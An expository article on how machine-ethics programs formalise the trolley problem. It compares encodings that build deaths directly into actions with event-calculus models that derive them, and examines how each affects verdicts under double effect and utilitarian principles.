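# Formal models of the trolley problem in machine ethics: death as a built-in effect of an action

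## The trolley dilemma and the parts of a formal model

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can save them, but one other person will then die. Machine ethics, the field that builds programs to judge whether an action is permissible, uses the problem as a standard test. A logic-based program needs the story written in a formal language. The modeller can state outright that pulling a lever kills one person and that doing nothing kills five, or state only how the lever, the trolley and the people behave and leave the program to derive the deaths. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, argue that stating the deaths outright distorts the moral verdict. If they are right, a program's verdict on an act depends partly on how the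 modeller wrote the story.

### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch case, a trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the agent stands on a bridge over the track next to a heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him off so that his body blocks it. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, yet most people accept pulling the lever and object to pushing the man.

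Neither case appears in the paper that started the literature, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). The paper compares the driver of a runaway tram with a judge. The driver can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. The judge can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot asked why people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, yet are appalled by the judge's plan. She answered that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to bring aid. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would be injuring one man in order to aid others.

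According to Hallvard Lillehammer in *The Trolley Problem*, a Cambridge volume he edited, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in 1976 and introduced the man on the footbridge in the same paper. Thomson (1985) added the bystander at the lever in a law review article, also called *The Trolley Problem*, to argue against Foot. A driver who fails to steer away kills five people with his trolley, whereas a bystander who leaves the lever alone lets five die. If killing one were worse than letting five die, the bystander would have to leave the lever alone, but Thomson held that he may pull it. Lillehammer notes that she later changed her mind. The change from driver to bystander makes "doing nothing" awkward to formalise, because five deaths follow from it but the bystander did not set the trolley going.

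Computer scientists use the trolley problem to test programs that have ethical rules built in. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of such programs, calls it the most popular dilemma in evaluations. According to the survey, computer scientists want benchmarks, and without any other objective test they count an implementation as successful if it resolves a dilemma in a particular way. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, also describe the problem as popular, though they wrongly credit Foot with the pushing case. They point out that people disagree about the right answer to many of these problems, so a tester has no correct output to check against.

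The two cases together make a harder test than either does alone, because the death toll is the same but the common verdicts differ. A program that only counts deaths cannot reproduce both verdicts. The stories are also simple, with few people, two options and certain outcomes. Sarmiento and colleagues see this simplicity as part of the problem, because shortcuts that work on such stories hide how hard it is to formalise a real situation.

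Recent work still uses trolley cases. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make a sequence of decisions, draws on them, as does *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for language models. The footbridge prompt in *CORDA* states that the push will save five people and that the person pushed will die. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), which is about lying, begins by observing that machine ethics has concentrated on physical actions, and gives the trolley problem as its first example.

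### Two jobs for the modeller

Sarmiento and colleagues divide the work into formalising the situation, which means writing the story so that the program reproduces its sequence of events, and formalising the moral principle that the program then applies to those events. The field had made good progress on principles by 2022. Sarmiento and colleagues list nine that researchers had already formalised, six consequentialist (the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences) and three deontological (it depends on features of the action itself).

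They think less of the work on situations, and illustrate the difficulty with a program that must decide whether to make a vaccine compulsory. At first the conflict is between personal liberty and collective safety. The reasoning changes if a significant part of the population is allergic to the vaccine, and changes again if most of the allergic people share a gender or an ethnicity. The modeller could keep the same moral principle throughout, but a program whose description of the situation omits the allergy will get the case wrong however good its principle is.

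### Fluents, actions and exogenous events

Sarmiento and colleagues describe situations in an action language, a formal language for working out how the world changes when someone acts. A *fluent* is a property that is true or false and can change over time. A *state* gives a truth value to every fluent. Time runs in steps, and events change the world from one state to the next.

Every event has *preconditions*, which must hold for it to occur, and *effects*, which are the fluents it makes true or false. An *action* also needs an agent's decision, so it might not happen even when its preconditions hold. An *exogenous event* needs no agent and happens as soon as its preconditions hold, unless an event with higher priority blocks it.

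A small version of an example in the same paper has a lamp with a switch and faulty wiring. The fluents are whether the switch is closed, whether the lamp is lit, whether the wiring is faulty and whether there is a fire.

- **Press** (action). Preconditions: none. Effect: the switch is closed.
- **Light up** (exogenous event). Preconditions: the switch is closed and the lamp is dark. Effect: the lamp is lit.
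- **Catch fire** (exogenous event). Preconditions: the switch is closed, the wiring is faulty and there is no fire. Effect: there is a fire.

At the start, the switch is open, the lamp is dark, the wiring is faulty and nothing is burning. The agent presses the switch. In the next state, the switch is closed and everything else is unchanged. The preconditions of both exogenous events now hold, so both occur, and one step later the lamp is lit and the room is on fire. The wiring is still faulty, although the model does not restate this at each step, because a fluent keeps its value until an event changes it. This property is called *inertia*.

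Now suppose the agent presses again. The action takes place, but the switch is already closed and nothing changes. For this reason the action language separates the effects listed for an event from its *actual effects*, the listed effects that did not already hold. Writing S(t) for the state at step t and A for the actual effects of the events at that step, the rule for moving forward is

S(t+1) = (S(t) minus the opposites of A) together with A.

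The modeller could have saved a line by listing the fire among the effects of pressing the switch, making it an *intrinsic effect* of the action. Sarmiento and colleagues advise against this for two reasons. The model loses generality, since pressing the switch would also burn down houses with sound wiring, and the shortcut may influence the ethical evaluation. In their alternative, the fire comes from a separate event, so the program needs a definition of causation to trace the fire back to the person who pressed the switch.

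### Double effect and a count of the dead

The principle at the centre of the dispute is the doctrine of double effect, which PhilPapers' *The Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. In the form that Sarmiento and colleagues give for programmers, an action is permissible only if it meets four conditions:

1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
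3. The agent intends no bad consequence.
4. The bad consequences are not greater than the good ones.

Philosophers often state the doctrine more briefly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a special permission to cause death incidentally in pursuit of a good end, combined with a general prohibition on causing it as a means to that end. Foot defined the doctrine through intention alone and held that people intend their means as well as their ends, so the conditions on means and on intention largely merge. A program has reason to keep them apart, because in the model that Dennis and Fisher describe, the modeller lists what each action is intended to achieve, while the program identifies which consequence is a means to which by tracing causes. Foot's definition also lacks the requirement that the action not be bad in itself, on which the later argument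 depends.

On the usual reading, pulling the lever passes all four conditions. The death of the man on the side track does not help save the five. Thomson tests this by imagining that he vanished just before the bystander acted, in which case the bystander could still have saved them. She thought this test too simple to settle every case. If the man on the footbridge vanished, the trolley would run on and kill the five. Pushing him therefore fails the condition on means, provided that his death, and not just the blow to his body, counts as the means.

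An act utilitarian asks a much simpler question, whether another available action has better consequences overall. In the trolley stories, this means comparing final states, with one person dead in one and five in the other. Pulling and pushing rank equally, and both are better than doing nothing. How the modeller describes the way that state came about makes no difference, as long as the same people die. Double effect also depends on what the act is, what led to what, and what the agent was aiming at. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) claim the first computational simulations of the doctrine in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. To run them, they had to write out a set of trolley problems in a logic of events and times.

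Dennis and Fisher ran into this sensitivity when they modelled a smart home on fire at night. Having the lights on had a value of −1, because it used electricity, and having the people safe had a value of +10. The people could leave only if they could see, so the system had to turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. A rule that adds up consequences would permit this, since the total is +9. Under double effect, however, having the lights on was a bad consequence serving as a means to a good one, so the program classified the evacuation as impermissible. The designers had not expected this and at first could not agree on a remedy. They now lean towards recording electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that the negative value is no longer in the chain of events leading to safety. This reverses the verdict by changing the description of the house while keeping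 the moral principle the same.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

The word "intrinsic" appears in both the description of the situation and the moral principle, with different meanings. In the description, an *intrinsic effect* is a change that the modeller attaches directly to an action instead of deriving it through later events. It need not have any moral weight. For example, pressing the switch has the intrinsic effect of closing it. In the moral principle, an *intrinsically bad act* is one that is wrong in itself, apart from its further consequences.

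One test for wrongness of that second kind is to remove the harm and ask whether anyone still has a complaint. Thomson holds that shoving a man off a footbridge infringes a right of his even if the fall does not harm him. But if a bystander turned the trolley onto the side track and it miraculously missed the man there, the bystander would not have wronged him. She warned against regarding an act as "a solid nugget, without internal structure", because what matters in these cases is the means by which the agent kills and saves.

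A formal model can record separately whether an action leads directly to a death and whether the action is bad in itself. Dennis and Fisher assign one number to each action for its own value and another to each consequence, and the first condition in their version of double effect checks only the action's number. A modeller could therefore record that pulling the lever leads directly to a death and still give the pulling itself a value of zero. Sarmiento and colleagues, however, say that an action counts as intrinsically bad in relation to the right to life once death is among its intrinsic effects. The main dispute is over whether that inference holds.

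### The switch case written twice

A *direct encoding* makes death an intrinsic effect of the agent's choice:

1. At the start, all six people are alive.
2. The agent either pulls the lever or does nothing.
3. **Pull** (action). Effect: the one person on the side track is dead.
4. **Do nothing** (action). Effect: the five people on the main track are dead.

These lines do not represent the trolley, and the tracks are only labels for the reader. The program would calculate in exactly the same way if "pull the lever" were replaced with "shoot". Doing nothing is represented as an action whose effect is five deaths.

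A *dynamic encoding* lets the agent change only the lever:

1. At the start, the trolley is short of the junction, the lever points to the main track, five people stand on that track and one on the side track, and all six are alive.
2. **Pull** (action). Effect: the lever points to the side track.
3. **Reach the junction** (exogenous event). Precondition: the trolley is short of the junction. Effect: it is at the junction.
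4. **Enter a track** (exogenous event). Precondition: the trolley is at the junction. Effect: it is on the track to which the lever points.
5. **Run over** (exogenous event). Precondition: the trolley is on a track where living people stand. Effect: those people are dead.

If the agent pulls the lever at the first step, the lever moves while the trolley rolls up to the junction. The trolley then enters the side track and kills the man there one step later. If the agent does not pull, inertia keeps the lever where it was and the same three exogenous events lead to the deaths of the five, so the model needs no separate rule for doing nothing. The final states contain the same deaths as in the direct encoding, but no action has a death among its effects, so the program cannot attribute any of the deaths to the agent without a test for causation.

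## Encodings that make death an effect of the choice

Published direct encodings are usually more detailed than the four lines given for the switch case. Most include a step between the choice and the deaths, such as "the train turns" or "the train hits one person", but the trolley has no position and takes no time to arrive. Many also specify which deaths are means and which are side effects. A program needs this distinction to apply double effect, and the modeller has to write it in if the program can't derive it from the model.

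### Killings with a label attached

In 2007, Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, turned six trolley cases into logic programs. A logic program consists of rules of the form "A <- B, C", meaning that A holds if B and C hold. The agent's possible decisions enter as *abducibles*, hypotheses that the program may assume in order to see what follows from them. In the switch case it assumes first that the agent watches and then that he throws the switch. These rules do most of the work:

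- `train_straight <- consider(watching)`. If the agent only watches, the train goes straight on.
- `end(die(5)) <- train_straight`. If it goes straight on, the story ends with five people dead.
- `redirect_train <- consider(throwing_switch)`. If the agent throws the switch, the train turns.
- `kill(1) <- human(X), side_track(X), redirect_train`. If the train turns and a human is on the side track, there is one killing.
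- `end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- redirect_train, kill(N)`. The story then ends with the five saved and N people killed, where the prefix `ni` marks the killing as not intentional.

The footbridge program has a different last rule, `end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)`, and here the label `i_kill` marks the killing as intentional.

Throwing the switch kills someone only if a human is on the side track, but watching always kills five, because the program contains no fact that places anyone on the main track. Pereira and Saptawijaya chose this difference deliberately. They regard watching as an omission that has only a bad consequence, and throwing the switch as an action that serves a goal but also has a bad consequence.

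The program then applies double effect as two filters. The first discards every scenario that contains an intentional killing. The second compares the number of deaths in the remaining scenarios. In the switch case, both decisions pass the first filter, and the program selects throwing the switch because it results in one death instead of five. In the footbridge case, the first filter removes the push, so the agent watches. If a heavy rock is also on the bridge, the program selects shoving the rock.

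The other four cases vary what stops the trolley. In the first, the side track loops back and a heavy man standing on it slows the trolley down. In the second, a heavy object behind the man slows it instead. In the third, a switch drops a man from the bridge into the trolley's path, and in the fourth, a switch collapses the bridge with a man on it. The programs' output was that the agent may act in the switch case, the case with the object behind the man and the collapsing bridge case, but may not use the man's body in the other three. These results match the majority judgments that the legal scholar John Mikhail had reported from experiments.

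The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pereira and Saptawijaya modelled each case separately and knew the common verdicts in advance. The runs confirm that the filters give the expected answer once a killing is labelled correctly, but they do not test whether a program could work out the label.

The printed rules for the switch case also fail when the side track is empty. `kill(1)` then no longer follows, and neither does the ending in which the five are saved, because that ending requires a killing. Another rule discards any decision that leads to no ending, so the program, taken literally, would reject the switch and let the five die. The fault is easy to miss because nobody runs the switch case with an empty side track. A rule for zero killings would fix it, and the footbridge program has one for the rock.

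### From a decision to an event to the deaths

Sarmiento and colleagues do not discuss that program when they describe models in which pulling the lever has a death as its intrinsic effect. They cite two others, and the first citation needs correcting. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, formalise the footbridge case and a dilemma about a military drone, and mention the lever only in an informal description of the trolley problem. The formal version of the switch case is in their earlier paper. There, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, connect the choice to the deaths with two functions. One maps each decision to an event:

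Event(move the switch) = train hits one person

The other maps the event and the current state to a new state in which five people are alive and one is dead. Doing nothing likewise leads to the event "train hits five people" and to five deaths.

Strictly, then, the death is an effect of a collision, not of moving the switch. In practice the difference is small, because the first function takes only the decision as its input. Moving the switch therefore produces "train hits one person" in any state of the world, even one with nobody on the side track. The model doesn't represent the trolley's motion before the collision. Sarmiento and colleagues correctly describe these dynamics as missing, but they misidentify the event to which the model attaches the death.

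In the moral part of the model, a separate function classifies the nature of each decision as good, neutral or bad, and this classification does not depend on the deaths. Bonnemains and colleagues stipulate that moving the switch and doing nothing are both neutral, and that pushing the man in the footbridge case is bad. The built-in death therefore does not make moving the switch bad in itself in this model.

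The program gives the following verdicts:

| Decision | Consequentialist | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the switch | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Do nothing (switch case) | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Push the man | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Do nothing (footbridge case) | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |

In the last row, double effect rules out both pushing the man and doing nothing, so the agent has no acceptable option. This is surprising because people usually invoke the doctrine to explain why the agent should leave the man on the bridge alone. Doing nothing is ruled out because it results in five deaths, which Bonnemains and colleagues assume are out of proportion to one life saved.

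Pushing the man fails on two counts. The action is bad by nature, and the modellers add a line stating that the man's death leads to the survival of the five, which makes the death a means. The program does not derive this line. In the formula, the means is the man's death, but in the sentence offered in its support, the five are alive because he "is pushed". No part of the model describes what stops the trolley, so the program cannot determine whether the death or the push is the means. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, remarking that a function from events to effects cannot distinguish bringing something about from preventing what would otherwise have happened.

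The 2018 paper shows that a verdict can depend heavily on which consequences are listed. Bonnemains and colleagues add one bad fact to the push, that the agent becomes a murderer, and assume that saving five lives does not justify it. They then test proportion in two ways. The push fails if every bad fact must be proportionate to some good fact, but passes if every good fact only needs some proportionate bad fact, since the man's death is proportionate to five lives. Without the extra fact, the two tests agree. In the drone dilemma, the drone can shield civilians from a missile by letting the missile destroy it. Its destruction is then the means of saving them, so the program classifies the sacrifice as unacceptable under double effect, a result the paper questions at the end.

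The second citation is to *Non-monotonic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus*, by Limarga, Pagnucco and colleagues (2020). The abstract gives autonomous driving and social robots as the test scenarios and does not mention the trolley, so the claim that the paper encodes the lever this way rests on Sarmiento and colleagues' report. The situation calculus is a logic in which each action leads from one situation to the next. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, a later paper from the same group by Limarga, Song and colleagues, describes the calculus's central device, the *successor state axiom*. It combines the effects of actions on a fluent (a property that can change) with the fluent's inertia (its persistence when no action changes it). A direct encoding of the switch case could use an axiom saying that the man on the side track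 is dead after an action if that action was pulling the lever or if he was already dead. A modeller could equally write axioms for the lever and the trolley in the same language, so the situation calculus does not require the deaths to be built in.

HERA, a system for robot ethics by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), uses structural equations, which give the value of each variable as a function of others. One equation makes the death of the one person true exactly when the agent pulls the lever, and another makes the deaths of the five true exactly when he does not. This is also a direct encoding, with no trolley and no passage of time, but HERA applies a but-for test to its equations. Sarmiento and colleagues attribute built-in deaths to the lack of a mechanism for establishing causes, yet they list HERA among the few systems that have one. A model can therefore test for causation without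 representing the trolley's movement.

### The case for stating the deaths outright

The outcomes in the trolley story are certain, with no chance that the brakes recover or that someone jumps clear. A modeller can encode the story by writing down the two outcomes, but modelling the trolley's movement requires facts that the story doesn't give. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia model the movement in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), and they put the five people on section 4 of the main track and the one person on section 3 of the side track. They say they chose these sections arbitrarily. The section numbers have no moral importance, but each added fact is one more that can be wrong.

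A short model is also easy to check against the story, which helps when the purpose is to compare moral theories. In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) wanted a machine that could switch between theories. In their version of the switch case, an automatic system that manages the tracks for a transport company can either switch the track, which kills a maintenance worker, or abstain, which lets five people die. Under utilitarianism, the system switches the track because fewer people die. It does the same under egoism, applied to the company's interests, because five deaths would bring worse publicity than one. Under divine command theory and Kantianism, it abstains. Modelling the trolley's motion would add nothing to the first two arguments, which depend only on the number of deaths.

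This holds for every principle that looks only at who is dead at the end. Let the value of a state be minus the number of dead. The two encodings of the switch case, one direct and one dynamic, then give these values:

| | Direct: pull | Direct: do nothing | Dynamic: pull | Dynamic: do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| After two steps | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
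| After three steps | −1 | −5 | −1 | −5 |

In the dynamic version, the trolley needs one step to reach the junction, one to enter a track and one to run people over. At the end, pulling the lever is better by four in both encodings, so an act utilitarian program pulls it.

Limarga and colleagues call this idea Consequential Equivalence: if two plans lead to the same final state, a principle must permit both or neither. They define it for two plans within one model. Extending it to two models of the same story takes some care because the final states are not quite identical: the dynamic one also records where the lever points and where the trolley is. If a modeller assigned a value of −5 to a trolley blocking the side track, pulling would be worth −6 in the dynamic encoding and doing nothing would still be worth −5, which would reverse the verdict. The direct encoding has no trolley to assign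 that value to. The two encodings are therefore equivalent only if nothing but the deaths counts and the dynamic model runs to the end, since after one or two steps its options are tied at zero.

Under these conditions, principles that disagree with utilitarianism also give the same verdicts in both encodings. Limarga and colleagues formalise a principle called No New Harm, which rejects a plan if it leaves a harm that was absent at the start, unless every available plan leaves the same harm. It rejects both pulling, which leaves one man dead, and doing nothing, which leaves five dead, because each option avoids the harm the other leaves. A principle they call hedonism permits only plans whose final state is better than the initial one. It also rejects both options, because −1 and −5 are each worse than 0. A modeller who works only with principles of this kind therefore doesn't need to make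 the trolley move in the switch case.

### The objection to hand-labelled intention

Most of the criticism of direct encodings concerns programs that apply the principle of double effect. Berreby and colleagues criticized the labels in the 2007 logic programs, which they reprint as `iKill` and `niKill`. These labels already contain the moral classification that the program ought to produce. A rule that forbids intentional killing only has to check for the label, because the modeller has already done the reasoning about what makes a killing intentional.

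Berreby and colleagues also argue that, because the label belongs to a particular outcome, the modeller needs a new program for each case, even when the cases share most of their features. This duplicates work and makes inconsistency more likely. They add that the rules state the link from the act to its outcome instead of inferring it, so the program has no basis for an account of responsibility, and the model cannot generate new dilemmas on which to test a moral principle. They want a description of the world that contains no ethics, with the moral principle as a separate layer on top.

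The complaint is correct that Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a new program for each case, but their approach did not require it. Berreby and colleagues say that nothing in the conditions of the footbridge rule indicates whether the killing is intentional. However, the conditions require that whatever stops the train be human, which is a clue. A modeller could generalize this into a rule that a killing is intentional whenever a human body stops or slows the train. This rule labels all six cases correctly. It marks the killing as intentional on the footbridge, on the looping track and in the case of the dropped man. It does not do so in the other three cases, because nothing stops the train in the switch case, and a heavy object or the bridge stops it in the other two.

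Such a rule would remove the duplication but would not answer the deeper complaint. It works because the six stories are similar, and it would be useless for a case involving a house fire or a drone. The modeller would also still have written the definition of intentional killing for trains, after seeing which verdicts people give.

The Kantian argument in Rautenbach and Keet shows what can go wrong when the program cannot infer the link between the choice and the death. One of its premises is that switching the track treats the worker as a mere means to saving the others, although his death in the switch case is usually read as a side effect. The model specifies only that one option kills one person and the other kills five, so nothing in it conflicts with the premise. In the same model, abstaining counts as killing five in the utilitarian argument, but only switching counts as direct killing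 under divine command theory. Rautenbach and Keet acknowledge this limit in a note, saying that they consider only direct causality and that philosophers disagree about whether abstaining is also killing.

The researchers who wrote the 2007 programs later used counterfactuals to answer the complaint about labels. The program now tests whether the agent would still have reached his goal if the harmful effect had not occurred. The effect is a side effect if he would have, and a means otherwise. To run the test, the program sets the effect to false, keeps the other circumstances as they were and applies its rules again. As in Thomson's test of imagining that the man had vanished, hitting him is a side effect in the switch case and a means on the footbridge.

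With the counterfactual test, the modeller no longer assigns the label, and the same question applies to every case. The answer still depends on the program's rules, and the 2007 rules for the switch case would produce the wrong one. In that program, the five are saved only in an ending that includes a killing. Removing the killing also removes the rescue, so the test would classify the death on the side track as a means and forbid the agent to pull the lever.

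The 2007 rules give the common verdict on the footbridge, but only because the ending in which the man's fall saves the five also includes a killing. Under these rules, the test classifies the death as a means in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. If the modeller drops the requirement that the rescue include a killing, the rescue follows from the trolley's turning in the switch program and from its stopping in the footbridge program. The test then gives the right result for the switch case. But on the footbridge, a heavy body on the track stops the trolley whether or not the person dies, so the death would count as a side effect. To keep the common verdict there, the modeller would have to test whether the collision is a means, instead of the death. Both changes depend on a description of where the trolley goes and what stops it.

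## Encodings that move the trolley: the event calculus

Berreby and colleagues wrote their 2015 model of the trolley problem in the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about change that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. In this logic, events initiate some fluents and terminate others, and the rest persist by inertia. The 2015 model adds exogenous events, called automatic events, and fluents without inertia, which hold for one time point and then lapse unless an event initiates them again.

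### Numbered tracks and three groups of people

A single model covers both the switch case and the footbridge case. Each track consists of numbered sections. At time 0 the trolley is on section 0 of the main track. Five people (group 1) are on main section 4, one person (group 2) is on side section 3, and one more (group 3) is on a bridge. All seven are alive. Four kinds of event can change this situation:

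- **Switch** (action). Precondition: the trolley is on main section 0. Effects: it is no longer there, and it is on side section 0.
- **Push** (action). Precondition: the person is on the bridge. Effect: the person is on a section of track, which in the published run is main section 2.
- **Run** (exogenous event). Precondition: the trolley is on a section. Effect: it is on the next section of the same track.
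- **Crash** (exogenous event). Preconditions: the trolley and a group of people are on the same section. Effects: those people are dead, and the trolley is no longer on that section.

The run event puts the trolley on a new section of track without removing it from the old one, so the modellers make the trolley's position a fluent that lapses after one time point. They also give crash priority over run, so only the crash occurs when both are possible. A trolley that hits someone therefore never reaches the next section, which is how the man from the bridge saves the five. His weight does not matter, since anyone on the track stops the trolley in this model.

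The program uses answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy all the rules. One rule requires the agent to perform exactly one of the two actions, switching or pushing, at time 0, so the agent cannot stand by.

### From the switch to the crash

The published output for the switch lists the events at each time point, and the trolley's position follows from them:

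| Time | Position of the trolley | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | main 0 | the agent switches; the trolley runs on from main 0 |
| 1 | side 0 and main 1 | the trolley runs on from side 0; the run from main 1 is suppressed |
| 2 | side 1 | the trolley runs on |
| 3 | side 2 | the trolley runs on |
| 4 | side 3 | the trolley crashes into group 2; the crash suppresses the next run |

The rules do not list death as an effect of switching. The person on the side track dies because the trolley rolls along three sections and reaches the fourth, where the person is standing. If the side track were empty, the same rules would let the trolley roll on without hurting anyone, whereas the 2007 logic program would reject the switch even then.

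### How the program derives consequences and preventions

The program uses a relation called *consequence* to connect the death at time 4 with the choice at time 0. A fluent is a consequence of an event if the event occurred, the fluent is one of the event's effects, and the fluent then held. An event is a consequence of a fluent if the fluent is one of the event's preconditions, the fluent held, and the event occurred. The program joins these links into chains, which makes the crash a consequence of the switch. The switch put the trolley on side section 0, which made the first run possible, which put the trolley on side section 1, and so on up to the crash.

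Berreby and colleagues chose causal chains over a but-for test because of cases with a backup cause. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw his if she does not. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, so the but-for test does not count her throw as a cause. A causal chain still connects her throw to the broken glass, whatever Billy would have done.

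A chain of actual events cannot account for the five survivors, because the crash that would have killed them never happened. For this the model has a second relation, *prevents*. One event prevents another under three conditions:

1. The first event terminates a fluent from which a chain of possible effects and preconditions leads to the second event.
2. The other preconditions of the second event hold.
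3. The second event never occurs.

The switch terminates the trolley's position on main section 0. The listed effects and preconditions lead from that position, section by section, to main section 4 and a crash into group 1. The remaining precondition for the crash holds because the five are standing on that section, but the crash does not occur, so the program concludes that the switch prevented it. Berreby and colleagues could instead have simulated the world with and without the switch and compared the results, but that would have required further processing outside the program.

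### A trolley on two tracks

In the published run, the trolley is in two places at time 1. Its position on main section 0 satisfies the preconditions of both switch and run, so both occur at time 0. Switch moves the trolley to side section 0, while run moves it to main section 1.

The output lists the run from main section 1 as "overtaken", the model's term for an event displaced by another with higher priority. The extra trolley's position on the main track then no longer holds, and only the trolley on the side track continues. This fits the principle in Berreby and colleagues' description of the model that at most one exogenous event can occur at each time point.

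The paper's printed rules do not enforce that principle. One event can overtake another only if a priority fact ranks the two, and the only such fact in the paper ranks crash above run. No crash is possible at time 1 because nobody is standing on either section, so both runs should occur and both trolleys should keep rolling. At time 4, one reaches the person on side section 3 and the other reaches the five on main section 4, so all six die under the printed rules.

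The program that produced the published output must have contained another rule that ranked the run on the side track above the run on the main track. This ranking determines who dies, although nothing in the story corresponds to it. With the opposite ranking, the run on the side track would lapse and the five would die even though the agent had thrown the switch.

The moral rules would not expose the error, because the program would still permit the switch. If all six die, the switch has prevented nothing and has no good effect. The conditions on means and proportion apply only to actions with both a good and a bad effect, and the program permits any action that breaks no rule. In a later paper, *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017), Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia acknowledge that double effect does not cover actions with purely bad effects,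 and they recommend adding a consequentialist principle.

The program finds a prevention for the wrong reason even in the published run, where the five survive. It counts the switch as a prevention because the switch removed the trolley from main section 0. But the trolley had already run on to main section 1 by then, and its position on section 0 would have ended anyway. The five survive because the program suppresses the trolley's next run. The definition of prevention checks whether an action removed a link in the chain, but not whether it did so in time.

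Trying to fix this by ranking switch above run would introduce another fault. The rule for overtaking requires only that the higher-ranked event be possible, not that it occur. Switching is possible at time 0 even when the agent pushes the man instead, so the trolley would fail to run, its position would lapse, and it would vanish from the track.

A better repair is to follow the earlier dynamic encoding, where the agent moves only a lever and the trolley reaches the junction one step later. The modeller could also add a constraint that the trolley is never in two places at once. This alone would not fix the model, but it would reveal the problem by making the solver reject the switch run. A similar constraint for people would catch a smaller error in the footbridge case, where the push puts the man on the track without taking him off the bridge.

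These errors are harder to notice than a wrong number of deaths in a direct encoding, where the rule for the action contains the number. In the 2015 model, each rule looks reasonable by itself, and the published run ends with the expected one person dead and five alive. The fault appears only in the intermediate states. A dynamic encoding gives a program more to reason with, but the modeller has to check the trolley's movement as well as the outcome.

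### Moral rules in a separate layer

Berreby and colleagues separate the description of the world from the moral rules to move moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. Their world model therefore has no label for an intentional killing. In the moral rules, being alive is a right and any event that ends a right is undesirable, so every crash is undesirable.

The conditions of double effect then refer only to desirable and undesirable events and the relations between them. One rule forbids an action that leads to an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event. Three more rules cover the other combinations of causing and preventing. For Berreby and colleagues, using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it, so they do not need to represent intention separately. To check proportionality, the program compares the numbers of people involved.

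None of these rules mentions a trolley, so a modeller could apply them to a house fire without rewriting them. The modeller can also change the facts without changing the ethics. Berreby and colleagues report that if the five and the one swap places, the program forbids diverting the trolley.

The 2017 framework divides the work further, into four models. An action model determines what happens, and a causal model traces what led to what. A model of the Good assigns value to events, and a model of the Right uses the other three to determine which actions are permissible. Modellers can replace any one of the four and keep the others to see what difference it makes.

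Berreby and colleagues demonstrate this with a doctor who must choose among three treatments, each for a group of 100 patients. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20. Beta cures 30 and kills 25. Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of the cured survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. In the first version, the good is helpfulness, so each cure counts as +1 and each death as −1. The totals are −5, +5 and +20, and act utilitarianism selects gamma.

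In the second version, the good is respect for the right to life. Every surviving patient now counts in a treatment's favour, including those for whom it did nothing. The totals become 60, 50 and 40, and act utilitarianism selects alpha. Double effect permits only beta in the first version but both alpha and beta in the second, although the facts about the treatments do not change.

Double effect forbids gamma in both versions because the deaths are a means to some of the cures. However, the world model contains no transplant. A single line states that the deaths in the gamma group directly benefit the same number of patients, and without it the deaths would not count as a means. The line contains no moral terms, so the model still separates facts from ethics. But that separation does not stop modellers from building in the outcome, and here they stated the causal link that decides the verdict,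 much as Bonnemains and colleagues stated that the man's death leads to the survival of the five.

The 2017 framework also drops the limit on exogenous events, so every such event occurs as soon as its preconditions hold. This is more realistic when several things happen at once, such as a lamp lighting up while the wiring catches fire. But it would break the 2015 trolley model because, without a priority for crash over run, a trolley that hit the man from the bridge would also roll on and kill the five. The problem does not arise in the medical example, where no event needs to block another. The action language of Sarmiento and colleagues combines simultaneous events with priorities.

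Later work kept the layers and extended the account of causation. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, added counterfactual questions, including whether an outcome would still have happened if the agent had acted differently and whether it was avoidable at all. Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) present their framework, ACE (Action-Causality-Ethics), as the continuation of this series.

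### A formula for the trolley's position

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, also starts from the event calculus, but it uses a *trajectory axiom* instead of a separate run event for each section. Under this axiom, a trolley that has been on a track for Δ time steps is at position Δ. If nobody acts, the program can derive directly that the trolley is at position 23 at time 23. The model therefore needs no ranking between one movement and the next, although the switch must still take the trolley off the first track.

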